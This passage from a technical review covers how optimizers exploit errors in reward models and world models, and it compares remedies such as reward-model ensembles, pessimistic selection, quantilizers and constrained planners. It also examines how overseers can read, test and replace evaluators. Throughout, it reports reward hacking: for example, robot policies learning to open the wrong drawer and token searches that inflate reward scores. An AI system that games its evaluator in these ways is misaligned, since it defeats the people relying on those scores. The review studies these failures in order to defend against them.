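The match therefore didn't test whether KataGo still misjudges rings, but it does give a sense of how much the attack helps. The best human player, playing normally, lost a game to KataGo even with a two-stone handicap, whereas the expert using the ring attack had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

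## Controlled tests of ways to limit exploitation

Training KataGo on the ring attack corrected a known mistake. Designers usually don't know where their evaluator is wrong, so they also need remedies that work without this knowledge. Some remedies lower the scores of doubtful options, some relax the rule of always choosing the top-scoring option, and some keep unusual candidates out of the search.

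### Changing the score

#### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model may overrate an answer because of an accident of its training, such as the random numbers it started from. Reward models with different accidents will probably score that answer lower. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models and three ways of combining their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

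$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i \qquad \text{penalised mean: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

Suppose four of the five models give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a good answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher mean, at 2 to 1.5. The good answer ranks first under the worst-case rule, by 1.5 to 1. It also ranks first under the penalised mean with $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives the bad answer 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. If all five models gave the bad answer 6, it would rank first under every rule.

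Coste and colleagues used the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large gold model replaces human judges. In the main comparison, they trained the five proxies, each with 44 million parameters, on the same 46,000 comparisons with different random seeds. In half of the tests, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. With correct labels, every rule gave best-of-n a final gold score about 30% higher than a single proxy did. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. The gold score eventually fell as $n$ grew under the plain mean, but not under the two more cautious rules, even at $n = 12{,}500$.

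The cautious rules were less effective in reinforcement learning, where they reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how independent the members of an ensemble are. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and turned each into five reward models for each task. The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. When a reward model scored its top choice too high, models that shared its pretraining tended to do the same,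 while models with different pretraining scored that answer much lower. Coste and colleagues built all their ensembles from one pretrained network, so the members were less independent than they could have been.

Ensembles with varied pretraining resisted exploitation better than ensembles with shared pretraining, and both did better than a single reward model, but neither kind of ensemble stopped it. Models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and models tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants tuned for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. In one case, every reward model in the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

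The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues found no decline with best-of-n, but the other study's examples come from models tuned against the scores, and Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles were not enough in that setting. The data probably matter too. Coste and colleagues used a gold model to define the truth, so their proxies only had to copy it accurately. The other study used human preferences for two of its three tasks, and if human raters tend to favour long answers, every member of an ensemble can learn the same bias.

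Varied pretraining also takes a lot of compute. Before combining the scores, developers have to make them comparable, because each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would make the lowest score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

#### Disagreement penalties in planning

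Planners with learned world models use the same idea. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the well-known method MOPO, which lowers the reward of each imagined step by a weight $\lambda$ times an ensemble's uncertainty. MOPO uses these rewards to train a policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) instead penalises uncertain trajectories while it plans. Boyalakuntla and colleagues penalise only the value at the end of each plan, which becomes $Q - \eta(u)\,u$, where $u$ is the standard deviation of several critics' estimates and

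$$\eta(u) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1 + e^{-(u - \mu)/s}}.$$

The running averages $\mu$ and $s$ track the usual level and spread of the disagreement. The weight $\eta$ is half its maximum when disagreement is at its usual level and 88% of the maximum when disagreement is two standard deviations higher. This adjusts the penalty to each task, but if the robot enters a region where the critics disagree about everything, $\mu$ rises and the same disagreement then gets a smaller weight. Boyalakuntla and colleagues treat disagreement as a proxy for error, not a calibrated estimate of it.

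The evidence that such penalties help a planner is mixed. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) planned from 512 stored states, once with a single dynamics network and value estimate and once with the average over four dynamics networks and two value estimates. Executing the plans in the simulator showed that averaging made it harder for the planner to exploit one network's error. However, the test added a learned value estimate after the third action, so it could not reveal an error that both value estimates shared. The system also penalises disagreement when it replans from stored states for training. Applying the penalty when planning the robot's actions as well did not improve results on four humanoid tasks.

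*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) describes an ensemble that predicted better but planned worse than a single network. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using the same planner in every run. The ensemble of three networks had a mean squared prediction error of 0.90, compared with 1.47 for the single network, but the robot collided in 38% of runs with the ensemble and 14% with the single network. The paper argues that model uncertainty fails as a signal of risk because disagreement indicates what the networks have not learned, rather than what is dangerous. If all the networks correctly predict a crash, a penalty on disagreement does nothing to prevent it.

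*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests the uncertainty estimates of a robot-control system, distinguishes several ways in which an ensemble's spread can misrepresent its error. The spread may be wrong by a constant factor, which is harmless because the designer can adjust $\lambda$. It may describe the error of one step correctly but not the error that accumulates over a long plan. Some errors do not show up in the spread, and no value of $\lambda$ can compensate for them.

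#### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

A system can also look for unfamiliar answers directly, with a single reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, select the answer with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x, y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y) \rVert^2.$$

$T(x, y)$ is the reward model's representation of the answer at some layer. $P$ is a small network trained on the language model's ordinary answers to reproduce this representation. Its error is larger on answers unlike those in its training data, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Frey and colleagues used the same principle to recognise ground that their robot had never crossed. Training $P$ requires questions but not correct solutions.

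A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per question, and an older reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored them. $P$ was trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at the best number of samples, then at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
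| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both ("caution") | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution almost removed the decline. Yu, Wu and Block report a 15.5% improvement, but this compares their method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy with 512 samples. When both use 512 samples, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13%.

In the other two columns, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. This suggests that caution helped because the reward model was doing so much harm that any rule avoiding the answers it scored highest would have helped. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, caution moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format from near the top of 1,000 candidates to 996th place, and in another it put a short, correct and properly formatted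 answer first. Caution would also penalise a brilliant answer in an unusual style, and these tests did not measure how often that happens.

In a further comparison, $P$ learned to reproduce a random network's output instead of the reward model's representation, and accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%. A larger $P$ reproduced the reward model's representation more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it had also become good at reproducing the representations of strange answers.

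### Changing the selection

#### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues leave the scores alone and change how the system uses them. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has a setting $\beta$ for caution in addition to the number of samples:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights $w(y) = \max\{0, (\hat r(y) - \lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over these answers.
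3. Calculate $M = (R_{\max} - \lambda)/\beta$, the weight of an answer with the highest possible reward.
4. Go through a set of answers in random order and accept each with probability $w(y)/M$. Return the first one accepted.

Step 4 uses rejection sampling to return each answer with probability proportional to its weight multiplied by the probability that the language model writes it. Suppose four equally likely answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the system returns the top answer 75% of the time and the second-best answer otherwise. With $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the system returns the top answer 48% of the time.

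With this method, no answer becomes more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was before, however large $N$ is. With $\beta = 0.05$, the method would return the worthless answer from the earlier example, which has a probability of 0.001, at most about 2% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000.

The guarantee shows what the choice of $\beta$ involves. With the coverage coefficient $C$ and the typical error $\varepsilon$ from the analysis of best-of-n, and leaving out constants, the regret is at most

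$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

No method can avoid the first term. The second is the loss from passing over rare good answers, and the third is the loss from returning overrated ones. The best choice is $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, but the designer usually knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$.

Huang and colleagues compared the algorithm with best-of-8,192 on several sets of problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, relative to a single answer, for the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K.

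| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The algorithm prevented the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each case but did not tune $n$, so the comparison also favours the algorithm. They suggest that right-or-wrong problems are an easy case for best-of-n, since all correct answers are equally good, and that the algorithm's advantage might be larger for proofs, where the quality of the reasoning also counts.

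Yu, Wu and Block consider the algorithm too conservative. (Block worked on both methods.) The algorithm limits how far the returned answers may move from the language model's usual ones, and the limit applies equally to answers that fool the reward model and answers that are unusual because they are better. Yu, Wu and Block also point out that the algorithm seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$.

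#### Tuning the search pressure

Choosing $n$ well may therefore be enough. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a procedure for this, called HedgeTune. It also works for a softened best-of-n, which draws $n$ answers and returns answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the pick is random. For three answers with scores of 1, 2 and 3, $\lambda = 1$ gives the top answer a 67% chance and $\lambda = 5$ gives it 99%. HedgeTune converts scores to percentiles, then looks for the $\lambda$ at which score and true reward are uncorrelated among the answers the system would return. Below that point, higher-scoring answers still tend to be better, so raising $\lambda$ helps.

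In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the reward model was wrong only about the top 5%, where higher scores meant worse answers. With about 50 or more samples, softened selection with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxies of the kind Coste and colleagues used and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell with $n$, the tuned methods kept it at or near its peak. Where the proxy was wrong from the start, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which selects answers without using the proxy.

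The procedure needs true rewards for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as a judge. Any error in those rewards affects the setting. The sample also has to be large, because the performance of best-of-1,000 depends mainly on the top 0.1% of scores, and a few hundred labelled answers will include hardly any of those.

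Khalaf and colleagues also state an overly general theorem, that performance has at most one peak or trough as $n$ grows for any bounded true reward. A counterexample is a true reward of 1 for answers whose scores lie between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or above the 99.999th, and 0 for all others. By the exact formula for best-of-n, the average true reward is then 0.91 at $n = 100$, 0.10 at $n = 10{,}000$ and almost 1 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. A designer who finds one peak therefore can't be sure it is the only one.

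#### Quantilizers

Another approach sets the search pressure according to how much harm the designer can tolerate. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, an agent that maximises its stock market winnings might cause a crash if its objective doesn't take crashes into account. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from an action distribution $D$ that the designer trusts, such as that of human traders. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random, according to $D$, from the top fraction $q$.

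The safety argument is short. Restricting $D$ to its top fraction $q$ multiplies the probabilities of the remaining actions by at most $1/q$. Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the harm from action $a$, which the designer may know nothing about. Then

$$E_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_{D}[c],$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. With $q = 0.1$, expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. If human traders cause a crash once in a million actions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. The bound does not depend on how the evaluator is wrong. And no rule that keeps to the same limit on probabilities can reach a higher average score, because the quantilizer already gives the top-scored actions as much probability as the limit allows.

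Best-of-10 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, because it never raises an answer's probability more than tenfold. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n approximates a quantilizer by picking at random from the top-scored fraction of its samples.

Quantilizing loses the most value when the evaluator is good enough for a wide search to be safe. In the earlier example, where true values and errors are both standard normal, the best-scored of 1,000 options is worth 2.29 on average, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ gets only 1.24. The quantilizer gives up almost half the available value to guard against errors that would have done no damage.

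A long series of decisions can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose harm occurs only if six actions in a row all come from the top tenth. If the trusted distribution chooses each action independently, this happens once in a million runs, but a quantilizer that chooses each action separately from the top tenth causes harm every time. Quantilizing whole plans again limits harm to at most ten times its probability under the trusted distribution, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

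### Changing the candidates

#### Proposals close to the data

Standard sampling planners draw random commands, which may look nothing like the movements in a world model's training data. Eight unrelated joint commands, for example, make a four-legged robot twitch rather than walk. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to translate random numbers from a standard bell curve into realistic four-step movements. The planner still searches over random numbers, but each draw now decodes into a movement like those in the training data for the robot's current situation.

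On four standard tasks, success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over three kinds of world model. In a maze for the four-legged robot, success rose from 0.4% to 38% for goals two cells away. The gains disappeared without the training term that matches the codes of real movements to the bell curve. The world model was usually more accurate than before on the planner's first candidates, but not on the original data.

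Couso Coddou and colleagues also prove a bound on the average prediction error for these first candidates:

$$E_{\text{planner}}[e] \leq E_{\text{data}}[e] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible error and KL measures how much the encoded movements in the data differ from the planner's draws. The bound covers a single prediction step but not the later rounds of search, which can still hurt performance. In the two-room task with goals 80 steps away, taking the best of one round of candidates succeeded in 94% of attempts. Refining the candidates with the cross-entropy method lowered this to 69%.

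*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the search close to a trained policy. The policy controls a robot arm until a learned value function indicates that it has stopped making progress. The planner then varies the policy's proposed movement along the 13 directions that account for most of the variation in recorded movements, and picks the version with the best predicted outcome. After a few steps, the policy takes over again.

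The planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5% in 3,000 simulated trials, each run with and without it from the same starting point. It turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. It intervened in 94% of the runs that would have failed and 16% of those that would have succeeded. On four of the tasks, replacing the data-based variations with generic smooth ones lowered the success rate from 80.9% to 76.2%.

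Keeping the planner close to the policy reduced exploitation of the world model but did not eliminate it. On a task with a thin wine bottle, the world model predicted grasps that did not happen, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. The planner spoiled 12 runs on that task and rescued 9. The approach also needs a policy that is already nearly right, since the planner searches only for small corrections to it.

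#### Replanning when predictions fail

A controller can also check its predictions against what happens. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, let a robot continue with its current plan until the observed situation differs from the predicted one by more than a tolerance

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0\, e^{-\alpha_\delta d}\, e^{-\alpha_L L}.$$

Here $d$ is the recent difference between prediction and observation, and $L$ estimates how strongly the situation reacts to a given action, so the tolerance is small when predictions have been poor or when small movements have large effects, such as when a robot pushes a door near its hinge.

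The main benefit is less computation. On 30 simulated control tasks, the robot needed 54.5% fewer world-model queries than a controller that replans at every step, with about the same average score. A real arm succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 when replanning at every step, and needed over 80% fewer queries. When Cheng and colleagues added noise to the simulation, the robot replanned more often and kept its success rate. Blurred camera images also triggered replanning, even when the predictions were fine.

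This check detects errors in the world model only after they have had some effect, which is too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. It can't detect errors in the evaluator. If the evaluator rates a ditch as good ground and the robot drives into it as the world model predicted, prediction and observation agree and the plan continues.

### Costs, and errors that all evaluators share

Most of these methods give up some of the gain from a good evaluator to protect against a bad one, as InferenceTimePessimism did on GSM8K. The methods that restrict proposals are a partial exception. The restriction improved the average result in their tests, but it also prevents them from finding a good plan that is unlike anything in the data.

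Protection also has to depend on something other than the score. Several methods rely on a trusted baseline, such as the language model's ordinary answers, recorded movements or human behaviour. If the baseline is itself harmful, staying close to it offers little safety. Designers must also choose the strength of the protection ($\lambda$, $\beta$, $n$ or $q$). They can derive $q$ from a tolerable level of harm, but choosing the others well requires some measure of true value.

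| Remedy | What it relies on | Test against errors that all evaluators share |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles of reward models | Members that make different mistakes | Yes, by Eisenstein and colleagues: the errors remained |
| Disagreement penalties in planning | Members that make different mistakes | None in these experiments |
| Caution | Ordinary answers by the language model | Indirect: one reward model, measured by correct answers |
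| InferenceTimePessimism | The language model's own distribution | Indirect: one reward model at a time, measured by correct answers |
| Tuned or softened best-of-n | True rewards for a sample of answers | Indirect: proxies measured against a gold model |
| Quantilizers | A distribution with low expected harm | The proof covers every kind of error |
| Restricted proposals | Recorded movements or a trained policy | None |
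| Adaptive replanning | Observations that reveal bad predictions | None, and it can't detect evaluator errors |

Only Eisenstein and colleagues looked specifically for errors that every member of an ensemble makes. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, an error common to all the proxies could have lowered their gold scores, but an error the gold model also made would have counted as correct. The same is true of the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues with trained proxies.

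The GSM8K tests are harder to fool, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on any reward model. They therefore exposed Caution and InferenceTimePessimism to all the errors of the reward model in use, including any that other reward models share. Caution can in principle lower the score of an answer that a whole ensemble would overrate, provided the answer is unusual. It gives no protection against a mistake that the language model makes often and the reward model scores highly, because such answers look familiar. A quantilizer would also return that common mistake without violating its guarantee, since the trusted distribution already includes the harm.

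## Audits of what an overseer can read, test and change

Most of these remedies don't remove errors that all available evaluators share, so people have to find those errors by inspection. A separate evaluator is supposed to make inspection easier. That claim is too vague to check, so the table breaks it into five narrower claims and compares each with what a trained policy allows when it runs alone.

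| An overseer can... | Separate evaluator and optimizer | Single trained policy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the scores | Directly, for any option | Indirectly, from the probabilities of its outputs | Demonstrated |
| test the evaluator apart from the rest | Yes, but the result may not hold for another optimizer | Only by testing behaviour | Good for best-of-n with small $n$, weak for training |
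| replace the evaluator without retraining the optimizer | Yes | No, though researchers can sometimes edit the network | Demonstrated |
| add hard constraints | To whole plans | To single outputs | Demonstrated for simple rules |
| log the rejected options | With scores and predicted outcomes | With probabilities only | Possible, but nobody has shown that it helps |

### Reading the scores

Because a costmap has a number for every cell, the TravSUITE researchers could trace a failure at some traffic cones to the cells that the network had underrated. Text has no such map, but Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) came close to one in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and each model's vocabulary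 holds roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

Two of the models came from the same developer, but one scored "LOVE" highest and the other "freedom". The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to scraps of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this happens because such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data.

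They then compared the models' rankings with those of visitors to a website, who choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Over more than 7,000 items, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ties aside, this means that two models order about 78% of pairs the same way, and a model and the visitors about 65%. "Black people" ranked around 200th among the visitors and around 6,600th on average among the models. The visitors are not a representative sample and they also saw pictures, so some disagreement with them doesn't show a fault in the models. The disagreement between reward models matters more, because a developer can't swap one highly ranked model for another and expect the same values.

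Scoring every possible answer is practical only for single tokens, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues ran a search that swaps tokens to raise the score, deliberately exploiting the evaluator. The highest-scoring answer it found to "What is the best thing ever?" ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

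They also tried the obvious equivalent for a trained policy, which is to list its most probable answers. Fine-tuned language models mostly gave common openings such as "The" and "A", although a different prompt might have worked better. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use a better method. If developers train a model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ on a reward $r$ with a KL penalty, the ideal result is

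$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x, y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Any two language models thus define an implicit reward that an auditor can list token by token. The raw ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would write, so Christian and colleagues weight it by the tokens' average probability under the two models. As a check, they fine-tuned a small model to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted measure recovered those words better than the alternatives did. A policy is therefore partly readable, but the auditor needs a second model and learns only how the two differ.

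#### Where a score comes from

An overseer can read an evaluator's score but cannot tell from it why the evaluator gave it. The contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" depended on the language model each reward model was built on. In 27 positive versions of the question, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. In 27 negative versions, such as one about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. To establish the cause, Christian and colleagues had to train new reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after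 100,000.

Inherited values are thus one more reason why an ensemble with shared pretraining can agree on a mistake.

### Testing the evaluator by itself

Developers usually test a reward model on questions with known good and bad answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 such questions in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most questions have one right answer out of four, and the reward model has to score it highest, so guessing gets 25% on these.

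To test whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model selects answers, Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, then had each of 113 reward models select the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. This is strong evidence for best-of-16, but it doesn't extend to a much wider search. At $n = 16$, only 15% of the weight in the exact formula for best-of-n falls on the top 1% of scores, whereas best-of-1,000 depends mainly on the top 0.1%. The benchmark's questions have only four answers each, so they provide very little information about that top 0.1%. The 113 models also ranged from poor to excellent, and a high correlation is easier to get across that range than among the best few.

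The benchmark was a much weaker guide to training results. Malik and colleagues trained one language model against 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models that came from the same line of models as the language model and had learned from similar prompts all produced about the same result, though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The others produced clearly worse results, even some with top scores.

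*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained against it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the stand-in for true value. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for accuracy measures they had designed for this purpose. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, a judge saved partway through its training could be better to train against than the more accurate finished version.

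#### Why the optimizer matters

Shang and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose the best answer to a question has a true reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and is common, and all others have −1. Training on the exact rewards first makes the mediocre answer more likely, and can then stall there for a very long time. An evaluator that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would speed up training. The same error never helps in best-of-n, because an exact evaluator already picks the best answer if it is among the draws, and if it isn't, the faulty evaluator may pick a bad answer instead of the mediocre one.

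Conversely, an overrated answer that the language model hardly ever writes has almost no effect on a limited amount of training, as Shang and colleagues prove for a simplified policy, but best-of-n finds it once $n$ is large enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a small exact example in which moving a scoring defect changes the behaviour that each optimization method favours. An overseer can therefore test an evaluator separately from the optimizer, but can't certify it for every optimizer.

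#### Faults hidden in an average

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) audited 27 models for social bias. Most of the five they studied closely scored sentences that contradict a stereotype above sentences that confirm it when the stereotype was about race or religion, and below them when it was about gender or profession. These tendencies can cancel out, so a model with an overall bias near zero may still be biased. Among the 24 models with a published score on the first RewardBench, that score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on labelled tests of safety and morality, but −0.37 with avoidance of gender stereotypes. With so few models, the second correlation is compatible with no relation.

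Audits can also mislead. On one test of everyday moral judgement, a leading reward model chose the acceptable action in 39% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the wording of the prompt, the same model chose the acceptable action in 99.6%.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The evaluator, Robometer, scored camera images of each attempt. It passed the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%. The average hid this fault because wrong-drawer attempts made up only about a sixth of the failures, and the figure for the rest was about 91%.

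Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, so Robometer also passed the usual second test. But the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's record of task completion instead, the increases were 13.9 and 1.6 points, respectively. On a real robot arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% before training, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on the simulator's record.

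Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve little. If opening the wrong drawer scores as well as success, and training makes each 2.7 times as likely relative to the rest, the rates become 30%, 25% and 45%. An outcome can therefore become more common without outscoring success, as long as it outscores the attempts it replaces.

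This rule gives the overseer a better test, which needs only attempts by the untrained policy. Luo and colleagues applied it to a block-stacking task before training and predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Stacking of the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The rule's prediction held in all nine of their studies. These results are the best evidence so far that testing the evaluator can reveal a specific failure in advance, although the tester has to know which kind of failure to look for.

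### Replacing the evaluator

Replacing the evaluator in best-of-n takes almost no extra work. Malik and colleagues generated their 16 answers once and reused them for all 113 evaluators. Robotics researchers have changed only the costmap in a vehicle's software, and Stockfish's developers routinely replace its network while keeping the same search.

An overseer can do nothing comparable with a policy. Luo and colleagues repaired Robometer by redrawing the images before scoring them, putting every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. The repair needed no labels and worked well: success rose 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer openings rose 1.9. But it didn't change the policies that had already learned from the original scores, so the researchers had to train new ones from the starting policy, using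 about 5,000 simulated attempts for each.

The experiment also shows that developers can have a separate evaluator even when the finished system is a single network. They can read and test this evaluator during training as they would any other. After deployment, however, correcting the evaluator changes the system's behaviour only if the system still uses it.

Replacing an evaluator is risky even when it is easy, because the new evaluator has new errors that the optimizer immediately starts to exploit. In the driving experiments with three scorers, the same search raised the result slightly with one scorer and more than halved it with another.

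### Constraints and logs

A hard constraint removes options from the search however well they score. The AI researcher Yann LeCun claims that such planners can be safe by design, and his claim depends on these constraints. Off-road software does something similar when it adds a heavy penalty around an unmapped obstacle and plans again. The clearest test is KataGo's rule against premature passes, which stopped the first adversary completely but not the second.

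Designers can constrain a single network too. For example, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-type chess program, gives probabilities only for legal moves. A planner can also apply a rule to the consequences of an action. If a robot must never enter a cul-de-sac too narrow to turn around in, a planner with a long enough horizon can reject the route at the start. A filter on single steps may let the robot drive up to the point where every remaining step is forbidden. Both kinds of constraint depend on the system recognising what the rule is about. A ban on driving within two metres of a person does nothing when the sensors miss the person, and nobody can write an exact rule against giving bad advice.

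Logs are easy to produce. Best-of-n leaves a list of scored answers, and tree search leaves a visit count and an average value for every move it tried. A sampling planner may leave thousands of scored plans for a single movement. An engineer can use these logs to rescore old decisions with a new evaluator and see which would have changed. None of the studies tests whether people who read the logs notice more errors or notice them sooner. The logs also omit any option that the proposer never supplied.

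### Search inside the learned part

The comparison so far assumes that the search takes place in the hand-written part. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's policy network, which picks a move in a single pass, without any external search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one doesn't, and made three kinds of measurement:

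- They replaced the network's internal values for one square with values from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's next move but one would land (after the opponent's reply) mattered unusually much. Replacing it in one middle layer cut the chance of the correct move from, for example, 50% to 13%.
- They found a component that carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in it to zero had a larger effect than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together.
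- They trained a simple read-out on the internal values, and it predicted the player's next move but one with 92% accuracy.

Look-ahead was likely in these puzzles, so the results don't show how often the network relies on it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead can extend to seven moves, covers more than one line of play and depends heavily on the position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planner that played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The agent formed internal plans by a process resembling a search from both ends at once, and changing those plans changed its actions. In the Sokoban network studied in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the network failed on a very large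 level.

All of these networks choose actions, and none of the studies looked for search in an evaluator. Evaluators could plausibly search too, since Leela's position evaluator shares all but its last layers with the policy network, and Stockfish's network learned to estimate the results of searches. If an evaluator does look ahead, the log of the hand-written search contains only part of the search that led to the decision.

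#### Training a policy to imitate the search

AlphaZero-type programs also move search into learned weights deliberately. For each position $s$ in its training games, the policy $p$ learns to minimise

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(s, a)}{\sum_b N(s, b)} \log p(a \mid s),$$

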